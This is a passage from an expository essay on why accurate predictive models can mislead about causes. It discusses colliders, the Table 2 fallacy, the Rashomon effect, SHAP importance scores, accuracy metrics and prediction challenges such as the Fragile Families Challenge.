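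The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In the causal diagram, asthma raises the risk of death directly and lowers it through intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Under the hospitals' existing practice, having asthma may therefore have lowered a patient's risk. But a hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

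Whether the rule is a mistake depends on how it is used. An insurer could use it unchanged to forecast next year's deaths if the standard of care stayed the same. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes such a pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong". But the hospitals needed to know what would happen to a patient without intensive care, and the data contained few asthmatic patients who had gone without it.

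The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the coefficient and change it. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they could not find out what else the networks had learned.

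Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to records of 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few curves for pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUC was 0.858, higher than that of any other method they tried on these data, but it too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They again suspected that the reason was early and aggressive treatment, and proposed to edit or remove those curves if further investigation confirmed this.

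A readable model makes such patterns easier to find, but doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse and knew how hospitals treat patients who have both. They could not have discovered the danger from the test data. The test patients had received the same care, so deleting the rule would probably have made the model's score slightly worse.

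### Selection on a common effect

Two unrelated variables can predict each other if a dataset includes only cases selected on something that both affect. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a company, that half of them are talented, and that half have a relative on the board, with no connection between the two. The company hires anyone with either advantage:

| | Talented | Not talented |
|---|---|---|
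| Relative on the board | 250 hired | 250 hired |
| No relative on the board | 250 hired | 250 rejected |

Among the 750 employees, everyone without a relative on the board is talented, but only half of those with a relative on the board are. A manager could use family connections to forecast who will perform poorly, and the forecast would also be accurate for next year's intake. Among the applicants, however, connections are unrelated to talent. In the diagram, arrows point from talent and from connections to being hired. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a collider, and selecting on it, or including it in a regression, can create an association between its causes.

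The mid-year grade in the tutoring example is a collider as well as a mediator, because tutoring and hardship both affect it. Among pupils with the same mid-year grade, those with more tutoring must have had more hardship. In the original equations this does not distort the tutoring coefficient any further, because hardship affects the final grade only through the mid-year grade. Suppose instead that hardship continues to hold pupils back after the mid-year exam, so that Y = M − 0.2U + n. The regression on tutoring and mid-year grade then has an R² of 0.95 and a tutoring coefficient of −0.1. The forecasts are very accurate, but tutoring now appears slightly harmful, even though an extra hour still adds 0.5 to the final grade.

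### The Table 2 fallacy

The regression on tutoring and hardship gives the right effect for tutoring but not the full effect of hardship. In the original equations, its coefficient on hardship is −1, which is the effect of one more unit of hardship on a pupil whose tutoring stays the same. At this school, however, one more unit of hardship also brings a pupil one more hour of tutoring, which recovers half a point. The total effect of hardship is therefore −0.5.

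*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the layout of medical papers, in which the first table usually describes the participants and the second lists the coefficients from one regression. Readers tend to assume that every number in the second table has the same meaning. In a study of violence at work and the use of psychiatric drugs, for instance, the second table listed results for gender, age, education and income alongside the result for violence, with no note that they might need a different interpretation.

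Westreich and Greenland examine a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The coefficient on HIV is then the total effect of infection on stroke. The coefficient on smoking leaves out any harm that smoking does by making infection more likely, and the coefficient on age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or infection.

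They then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient on HIV remains correct, because holding smoking constant blocks the factor's only path to HIV. The coefficient on smoking is now confounded, and the coefficient on age is also wrong because smoking is a collider, meaning that age and the unmeasured factor both affect it. So a single regression, with a single level of accuracy, can give a correct estimate for the variable it was designed to study and incorrect estimates for the others.

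Researchers disagree about what to do with the other coefficients. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) advises against interpreting the coefficients on confounders at all. Westreich and Greenland would keep them if authors state which kind of effect each one measures, and they suggest a separate regression for each total effect of interest. Their position seems more reasonable, because a direct effect can be useful. The school can use the −1 for hardship to estimate how much worse these pupils would do if they lost their extra tutoring. But the coefficient is useful only to someone who has drawn the causal diagram and can defend it. The same applies to feature-importance scores, which measure how much a fitted model relies on each input.

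### Why more data cannot settle it

A researcher might hope that a large enough dataset would reveal the direction of the arrows. Suppose that one has the tutoring hours and final grades of a million pupils, with no other variables and no dates, and that everything in the example follows a normal distribution. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Equations | Effect of an extra hour on the grade |
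|---|---|---|
| Tutoring lowers grades | Y = −0.3X + noise | −0.3 |
| Low grades lead to tutoring | X = −1.09Y + noise | 0 |
| Hardship affects both | The original equations | +0.5 |

With noise variances of 0.23 in the first account and 0.84 in the second, all three accounts give tutoring a variance of 1.25, final grades a variance of 0.34 and the pair a covariance of −0.375. The two variances and the covariance determine the joint distribution of two normal variables measured from their averages. Any dataset the researcher could collect is therefore equally likely under all three accounts, which makes them observationally equivalent. Dates would rule out the second account, since a final grade cannot affect earlier tutoring, but would not help choose between the other two.

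Measuring a third variable doesn't necessarily help. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with three yes-or-no variables. In terms of pupils, suppose half have tutoring. Tutored pupils are confident and the others are not, with exceptions in 10% of cases. Confident pupils do well and the others do not, again with 10% exceptions. Then 82% of tutored pupils do well, and giving everyone tutoring would raise the school's rate from 50% to 82%.

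If the causal arrows are reversed, half of pupils do well for other reasons, doing well makes them confident, and confident pupils sign up for tutoring, with the same rates of exceptions. Every combination of the three answers is exactly as common as before. In both versions, tutoring and doing well are unrelated among equally confident pupils, so comparing those pupils does not distinguish the versions either. But in the reversed version, giving everyone tutoring would leave the share of pupils who do well at 50%.

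Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are the rule. They rank questions in three layers: seeing a variable's value, setting it, and asking what would have happened in a particular case if the value had been different. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost any causal system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. A system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over causal systems has zero probability of being an exception. Between the first two layers there are no exceptions, because for every causal system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the observed variables are associated, one way to build this other system is to let a single hidden common cause produce all the associations, so that changing one observed variable has no effect on the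 others.

Even a perfect experiment can leave open what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose a trial finds that half of pupils pass with tutoring and half pass without it. Tutoring may make no difference to anyone, or it may help half of the pupils and harm the other half. A tutored pupil who failed would have failed anyway in the first case, but would have passed without tutoring in the second.

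Causal inference is still possible under the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues note that observational data can often reveal parts of a causal diagram if the researcher adds fairly mild assumptions. In the example with confident pupils, the association between tutoring and doing well rules out a diagram in which the two are independent causes of confidence and nothing else connects them. But the theorem implies that researchers need some causal assumption from outside the observations. Lange and Kording conclude that answering causal questions requires either expert knowledge of which causal models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as experimental data.

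### How much of a forecast predates the person

Without identifying causes, an auditor can still test how much a model's accuracy depends on circumstances that predate a person's own actions. *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?* (Hardt and Kim, 2022) proposes tests for this, called backward baselines. The auditor chooses a set of background variables, such as age or parents' education. The simplest baseline is the accuracy of the best forecast of the outcome from these variables alone. If the full model does little better, it could be replaced by a forecast that treats everyone with the same background alike.

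Deleting the background variables from the model can't replace this test, because the remaining variables may contain information about them. In the tutoring example, the regression on tutoring and mid-year grade doesn't include hardship. Suppose hardship is fixed before a pupil starts school, so it counts as background. A forecast from hardship alone has an R² of 0.73, most of the regression's 0.91.

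A second baseline requires no outcomes. The auditor uses W to predict the model's forecasts rather than the outcomes themselves. Let h be the model's forecast and g the best prediction of h from W. If the forecasts are well calibrated within each background group, which means roughly that outcomes average 0.3 wherever the forecast is 0.3, then g is also the best prediction of Y from W, and

E(h − g)² = E(Y − g)² − E(Y − h)²

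The right-hand side is how much the model reduces squared error compared with forecasting from background alone. In the tutoring example it is 0.0925 − 0.03 = 0.0625. An auditor could calculate the same 0.0625 from the left-hand side using only the forecasts and the pupils' hardship, without the final grades. This makes the test practical for a commercial model whose owner will not disclose how it works.

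Hardt and Kim applied their baselines to three datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome | Background variables |
|---|---|---|
| 28,512 people in a 2019 US survey of medical spending | More than three medical visits, hospital nights or days of home care in the year | Age, sex, race, education, language and birthplace, among others |
| 39,720 records from a US income survey that began in 2014 | Household income above three times the poverty line in the next wave | Age, gender, race, education, marital status and citizenship |
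| Defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial measure of the risk of reoffending | Reoffending within two years | Age, race and criminal record |

In the medical survey, models that used only the background variables were nearly as accurate as models that also used detailed answers about health, work and insurance. This was true of all three kinds of model tested. The background variables also contributed substantially to the forecasts of income. The number of prior convictions seemed to account for all of the COMPAS score's predictive power.

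The COMPAS result depends heavily on the choice of background variables, W. Prior convictions reflect the conduct of the defendant as well as that of police and courts, so they hardly predate the person. Education and marital status are also partly a person's own doing. Hardt and Kim acknowledge that time is an imperfect guide to what counts as background and that the choice of W is open to debate. The COMPAS finding is better evidence that a single number can replace a complicated score than that the score merely reflects the past.

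They also argue that if a model's forecasts carry no information about the outcome beyond W, shuffling the forecasts among people with the same background would not reduce accuracy. Targeting help at individuals by their scores would then be no better than targeting it by background, so they recommend focusing on the background conditions themselves.

The point about targeting follows from the mathematics, but the recommendation needs causal evidence that the baselines do not provide. Hardt and Kim make no assumptions about what causes what, so a background variable that predicts well may be only a proxy. A strong baseline also does not show that helping individuals is futile. In the tutoring example, hardship alone provides most of the accuracy, yet an extra hour of tutoring adds 0.5 to any pupil's grade.

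A model that goes well beyond background information can still be a poor guide to whom to help, because the people at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports an example from Athey in which the customers most likely to leave a company overlapped by only 50% with those who responded best to its efforts to keep them.

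## Equally accurate models that give different explanations

At the imaginary school, two regressions gave identical forecasts, but only one gave the effect of tutoring. With real data, many different models often predict the same dataset with nearly equal accuracy. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

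Breiman's main example is a linear regression limited to five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. Analysts usually report the choice with the lowest error, but many others tend to have errors within 1% of the lowest, on test data as well as on the data used for fitting. Breiman gives three equations that use different sets of variables: 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27 in the first; 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22 in the second; and 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28 in the third. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

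The same thing happens with more flexible models. Breiman fitted a small neural network 100 times to simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting values. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. With decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce quite a different tree that was almost as accurate.

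This variety can help a forecaster, because averaging many competing models often improves accuracy. But it also makes it harder to tell which variables matter, since a difference in error of less than 1% is a weak reason to believe the explanation based on one equation over that based on another.

### The lasso and house values

Economists have seen the same effect in a large survey. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of house values from 150 variables in the 2011 American Housing Survey. They fitted several methods, including a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to 10,000 owner-occupied homes and tested them on 41,808 others. On those homes, ordinary least squares had an R² of 41.7%, the lasso 43.3% and the random forest 45.5%.

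They then split all 51,808 homes at random into ten groups and fitted a separate lasso to each, using the same penalty every time so that any differences would come from the data. The R² stayed roughly constant across the ten fits, but the selected variables changed markedly, and few appeared in all of them. An economist might have concluded from one group that a particular feature of a house had no bearing on its value, and from another group that it did.

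The reason is that many of the variables are substitutes. A house with more rooms usually has a larger floor area, so a model can use either to predict the price, and which one the lasso keeps depends on chance. In the example of the 50 pupils whose reading and writing at home were closely correlated, a lasso strict enough to keep only one of the two variables keeps whichever has the stronger correlation with the test scores in that sample. In about a third of samples this would be writing, although its effect is less than half as large as that of reading. The best forecast from writing alone has a squared error only 4% higher than that of the best forecast from reading alone.

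With 5,000 pupils, the lasso would almost never make that mistake. But each of Mullainathan and Spiess's ten groups contained more than 5,000 homes, and the lasso still selected different variables from group to group. A sample large enough to separate two overlapping variables may be far too small to separate 150.

### How importance scores work

Random forests and neural networks have no short list of coefficients to read, so researchers summarise them with feature-importance scores. Breiman's version for random forests, now called permutation importance, measures how much the model's error rises when the researcher shuffles one variable's values among cases not used in fitting.

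Breiman applied permutation importance to records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. An earlier analysis had selected four of the 19 variables as important. When Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 resampled versions of the data, none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them, and they concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Permutation importance singled out variables 12 and 17. A random forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two were highly correlated, so a selection procedure that kept one tended to drop the other, which made each look unreliable.

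Breiman took this as evidence that more accurate models give more reliable information. His forest had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression, whose coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. A logistic regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that every patient would survive. He was right that the forest detected something the regression missed, but its scores cannot show whether variable 12, variable 17 or something else that affects both caused the deaths.

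SHAP, now the most widely used method, divides up a single prediction. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which shares out a team's winnings among its members. The score for variable j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where p is the number of variables, S runs over every set of variables that leaves out j, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the variables in S are known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the variables in S come before j in a random order. So the formula imagines revealing the variables one at a time, records how far the prediction moves when j is revealed, and averages this over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

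The two methods can treat a proxy differently. Suppose that reading at home raises test scores and the number of books in the house has no effect, but pupils who read more also own more books. Reading, R, and books, B, are measured as deviations from their averages. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The score is y = R + ε, where ε is noise with a variance of 1.

If a researcher has found the true equation, ŷ = R, shuffling the reading figures raises the squared error from 1 to 3, while shuffling the book figures leaves it unchanged. But a model fitted for prediction may use both variables. Ridge regression on 50 pupils with λ = 10 gives expected coefficients of 0.7 on reading and 0.2 on books. With those coefficients, shuffling reading raises the error from 1.03 to 2.21 and shuffling books raises it to 1.13, so books now appear to matter, although they are only a proxy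 for reading.

SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to the proxy even when the model is the true equation. For a pupil with R = 2 and B = 1, the model predicts 2. If SHAP reveals reading first, the prediction rises from 0 to 2 and the books add nothing. If it reveals the books first, the average prediction rises to 0.8, because pupils with that many books tend to read more, and reading adds the other 1.2. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 1.6 to reading and 0.4 to books. Another common version of SHAP fills in the unknown variables with values from randomly chosen pupils, ignoring the correlation, and would give the books zero.

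### What the model uses, what predicts and what causes

The two versions of SHAP measure different things, so neither is wrong. The version that gives the books zero describes what the model uses, while the version that gives them 0.4 also reflects what can be inferred from the books about a pupil's reading. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) similarly distinguishes importance measures that describe a fitted model from those that describe how variables contribute to the outcome itself.

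Measures of what predicts the outcome differ among themselves too. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define several of them by how much the best possible forecast improves when it can use a variable. For reading and books, the reductions in squared error are:

| Measure | Reading | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance: the variable on its own | 1.00 | 0.64 |
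| Conditional importance: the variable added to the other | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley importance: the average of these two | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| For comparison, the causal effect of one more unit | 1 | 0 |

A school can decide which data to collect without knowing any causal effect. If it could collect only one figure, it might sensibly use marginal importance and count books, provided they were easier to measure than reading. It would use conditional importance and skip the books if it already had the reading figures.

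Here conditional importance happens to separate the cause from its proxy, but it fails when the data include a mediator, such as the mid-year grade. Tutoring then has a conditional importance of zero, even though it raises grades. Its Shapley importance is 18% of the total, but all of that comes from the association between tutoring and low grades, which has the opposite sign from tutoring's actual effect.

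A variable can also receive a high score when it is neither a cause nor a proxy. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a blood test for diabetes in patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, yet SHAP scores suggest that a large one lowers the risk. This is because glucose is a collider. With a reading of 130, a patient who ate 20 units of carbohydrate has a 99% chance of having diabetes, and one who ate 100 units has a chance of less than 0.1%, because the breakfast already accounts for the reading. A doctor should certainly use the information, but nobody should eat more toast to avoid diabetes. Martin and Haufe's correction gives breakfast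 a score of zero, but it requires a causal diagram.

Under random assignment, the questions about prediction and causation have the same answer, because a variable considered on its own has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect (*Null importance*, 2026). But researchers rarely apply importance scores to data from randomized experiments.

### Tests against known causes

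Many researchers read the scores causally anyway. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements from published papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and finds that no standard method supports them without strong extra assumptions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or the similar method LIME. It judges that 42.5% of them, and 16.1% of those in leading journals, treated the scores as evidence about the world and not just about the model.

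To find out how misleading this is, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases from formulas they had written, so they knew how each variable affected the outcome. They varied the number of variables, the correlation between them, and the numbers of curved and interacting effects. For each dataset, they picked the most accurate of many models and compared its SHAP scores with the true effects. On average, the scores mostly matched the direction and ranking of those effects. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between estimated and true importance fell to about 0.5. Correlation between the variables reduced the scores' accuracy more than the other factors did.

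The team also compared the ten best models for each dataset, which were within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one extreme case, in a dataset with 20 variables, the same variable ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. A variable's rank typically varied by about a tenth of the number of variables. SHAP's score for direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher for more accurate models, rising by about 0.10 with a five-point gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

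Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated 48 scenarios, 50 times each, with 200 or 1,000 cases and 10 or 50 variables. Some variables entered the formula for the outcome, some were proxies that were only correlated with a variable in the formula, and some were noise. The models included boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from a table of examples. One method refitted each model without each variable in turn and recorded the loss of accuracy. Given the number of variables in the formula, this method identified them with 94–99% success if the effects were simple and 79–83% if variables mattered only in combination.

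These results are encouraging, but they come from conditions that favour the scores. In both studies the data contained every variable in the formula apart from noise, and neither study tested how changing one variable would change another. Tests with such chains of causes give worse results. In one from *Causal SHAP* (2025), a standard form of SHAP gave scores near zero to sleep and diet, which both affected body-mass index, probably because body-mass index was also in the model and acted as a mediator. *FADO* (2026) includes a small causal model in which changing a variable with low importance would have a large effect. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compared scores with exact causal effects in simulated data. For variables at the start of the causal chain, two methods that use causal information ranked the effects almost perfectly, while the version of SHAP that allows for correlation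 ranked them much less accurately.

### Do accurate models have to be complicated?

If importance scores are unreliable, researchers might prefer a model simple enough to read directly. Breiman thought such a model would be less accurate, and he called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

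In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman's own discovery undermines the dilemma. If many models are about equally good, some of them are probably simple. Rudin pictures each model as a point in a space, with similar models close together. A large set of good models will contain whole neighbourhoods, and a complicated curve usually has a smoother one nearby that predicts almost as well. Noise makes the set larger, because complicated models fit the randomness in outcomes and do badly on new data. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

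Rudin also thinks Breiman compared forests with simple models that were weaker than they needed to be. His method built a tree by choosing one question at a time and never went back to improve the whole tree, because computers in 1984 could do little more. Researchers can now search for the best small tree directly. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, so a sum of curves, one for each variable, also counts.

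Bruce Hoadley, one of Breiman's original commentators, had already reported evidence for Rudin's side. He built credit scores at Fair Isaac and found that every model with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception. When Rudin predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, she also found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

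Noise also helps explain Breiman's results. In recognising printed letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, a forest cut a single tree's error from 12.4% to 3.4%. On diabetes, which is much harder to predict, it cut the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%. In the housing survey, too, the forest beat ordinary least squares by less than four points of R².

Rudin's argument applies often rather than always, because it assumes that simple models can come close to the complicated ones, and some relationships don't allow this. If an outcome depends on the product of two unrelated variables, each measured from its average, no sum of separate curves, one for each variable, can predict it at all. Rudin also wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems, which is no longer true. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations, where noise made up a fifth of the variance,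 the tabular foundation models predicted better than boosted trees for every type of formula. A regularised linear regression still did best when the true formula was linear.

Even where Rudin is right about accuracy, simplicity does not show which explanation is correct. Breiman's leading example of models that disagree is a set of 142,506 five-variable regressions, all of them simple. The readable pneumonia model was accurate but still implied that asthma protects patients. Rudin accepts that an interpretable model need not be causal, and gives the example of predicting reoffending from past crimes, which she says do not cause future ones. But that is also a causal claim, and reading the model cannot confirm it. It could be wrong, since a criminal record can make somebody lose a job, which may lead to another crime.

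### Studying all the good models at once

Researchers can also stop choosing a single model and examine the whole set of good ones, known as the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = { f in F : E[loss of f] ≤ ε }

Here F is the type of model, such as small decision trees, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. For some types, computers can now list every model in the set, and the researcher then reports the range of a variable's importance across them.

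Among linear models that predict from reading and books and have a squared error within 5% of the lowest, the coefficient on reading ranges from 0.63 to 1.37 and the coefficient on books from −0.37 to 0.37. Comparing these models shows that all of them use reading but some don't use books, which no single fitted model could have shown.

Differences in how the models in the set rank the variables are also a useful warning that an explanation may be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the more similar the ten best models' rankings were, the closer SHAP's ranking was to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79. Similarity between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging SHAP's ranking, with a correlation of 0.09.

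But models can agree and all be wrong about the cause. If nobody had recorded reading, the coefficient on books would range from 0.54 to 1.06 across all models within 5% of the best, and books would look indispensable. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, try to account for unrecorded variables. They used small decision trees to predict which of 10,459 borrowers would repay a line of credit within two years. The share of a borrower's accounts with a balance owing looked important on its own, but some good models could omit it once other variables were available. A risk score that banks buy from outside agencies stayed important in every good model.

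They then asked how informative an unmeasured variable, such as income, would have to be to make the bought score unnecessary. Their method widens the set to include models that would be good only for some values of the missing variable. The best tree was right 71% of the time. When they included trees that were right only 68% of the time, the score's importance could fall to zero. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that more interpretable information could easily replace the score, but their analysis shows only how informative the replacement would need to be, not whether any bank could find one. The researcher must also choose the size of the gap, ε, by judging what the data lack, because it cannot be estimated from the data.

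## What a high or low accuracy score shows

Researchers cannot use an accuracy score to choose between explanations that come from equally accurate models. The score also depends on choices researchers make before fitting a model, such as which cases to include and how to measure error, so the same forecasts can look excellent in one study and poor in another.

### How the choice of score changes the verdict

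Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) showed in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that the same model can look accurate or inaccurate depending on how it is evaluated. They used every Twitter post from February 2015 that linked to one of the 100 most popular websites, and predicted how many times people passed each post on, which is called the size of its cascade. Their linear model had one input, the average spread of the author's earlier posts. They then changed only the evaluation. The model left 60% of the variance unexplained when they measured R² on the whole dataset, but it could pass for "extremely accurate" when they measured AUC on part of the data. They thought a researcher could defend either design.

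Much of the disagreement arises because large cascades are rare. In an invented set of 10,000 posts, 300 become hits. A model flags 240 of the hits, but it also flags 970 of the other posts. One common score for such forecasts is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hits) with recall (the share of hits that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

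The table shows the model's scores on all the posts and on a balanced sample of the 300 hits and 300 typical other posts. For R², the forecast for each post is the hit rate in that sample among posts with the same flag status, flagged or unflagged.

| Score | All 10,000 posts | 300 hits and 300 others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts classified correctly | 90% | 85% |
| The same share if the model flagged nothing | 97% | 50% |
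| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| R² | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The model is right 90% of the time, but a rule that never predicts a hit would be right more often. Balancing the sample makes F1 and R² look far better without improving the model. For someone deciding which posts to advertise, the most relevant fact may be that four in five flagged posts are not hits, which neither the 90% nor the AUC shows. Hits are just as rare among real cascades. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) found that fewer than 3% reached ten retweets.

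### Persistence and early detection

A forecast can also score well because most things stay as they are. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited place 70% of the time. Someone who always guessed that place would be right 70% of the time without knowing why people go where they do. If the correlation between households' incomes in one year and the next is 0.9, and the average and spread of incomes stay the same, forecasting that every household will earn what it earned last year gives an R² of 0.8 but doesn't explain why some households earn more than others.

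Persistence also helps researchers who watch the start of a cascade before predicting its final size. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) compared cascades that had already reached a given size with the typical final size of such cascades. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) reports that some models given three hours of data on a cascade predicted its size four hours ahead almost perfectly, but did much worse 24 hours ahead.

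Hofman and colleagues argue that observing early results before making a forecast changes the question from explaining success to detecting it early. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, and a studio can use it to adjust the marketing, but it can't help anyone decide what kind of film to make. Early success may well cause later success, since popular things attract attention, but that doesn't explain the early success.

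### Skill world and luck world

When a forecast made in advance scores badly, the data or the model may be inadequate, or the outcome may be partly random. Hofman and colleagues describe two extremes. In "skill world", success depends almost entirely on a stable quality of the person or product, even if that quality is hard to measure. In "luck world", it depends almost entirely on outside events that are effectively random. Martin and colleagues express the role of luck as

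F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

where S is success, Q is skill, and R² is the score of a perfect model that knows everyone's skill exactly. F is close to 0 in skill world and close to 1 in luck world, where even the perfect model could do little better than predict average success for everyone.

Martin and colleagues fitted random forests to data on 852 million tweets to see how close they could get to a perfect model. The content of a tweet was almost useless for predicting its spread, with an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, raised the R² to nearly 0.2, and adding the author's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete information. Past success alone did almost as well as all the variables together.

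They took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is random. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Adding more variables would also fail to help if they all measured much the same thing and the dataset lacked something important. Past success is also a doubtful measure of skill, since an author may owe a large following to earlier luck. In simulations on an artificial network, where they knew each product's quality exactly, much higher scores were possible. The scores fell sharply when the estimates of quality contained small errors or when quality varied little between products.

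Researchers could distinguish luck from missing information more easily if they could run the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this in an experiment known as the Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", all starting from zero downloads, where participants also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

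Popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. In a second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity, and success became more unequal and less predictable. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

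The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so information about the songs or listeners could not have predicted how a song would do in each world. Yet the experiment provides good causal evidence, because random assignment let the researchers conclude that seeing other people's choices was an important cause of a song's success and made success more unequal and harder to predict. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers showed people download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

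### The Fragile Families Challenge

Nobody can run a childhood eight times, so researchers estimate the limits of predicting people's lives by having many teams try. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe the best-known attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

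- the child's grade point average (GPA)
- the child's grit, a measure of passion and perseverance
- the household's material hardship
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the main caregiver had been laid off
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

Teams saw these outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers used part of the other half as holdout data. The best R² was about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. An expert had chosen its four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome or a close substitute measured at age nine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions other social predictions in which a single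 variable, or information about a neighbourhood or district, was competitive with complex models.

In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted, 21% of caregivers had been laid off and 23% had taken part in job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that such differences in base rates make it hard to compare the Challenge's R² values across outcomes.

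The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to fail on the same families. A cleverer algorithm is therefore unlikely to have helped much with these data. The shared failures don't show that the outcomes were random, though, because every team was missing the same information.

Researchers had already published more than 750 papers using the study. Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile that apparent understanding with the poor forecasts. Researchers may understand children's lives badly. Prediction may be the wrong test, because understanding can also come from description or from estimates of causal effects. Or existing theories may be correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why lives should be hard to predict. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he had hoped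 the Challenge would uncover important variables that researchers had neglected, but that none had clearly emerged.

### Why the errors remained

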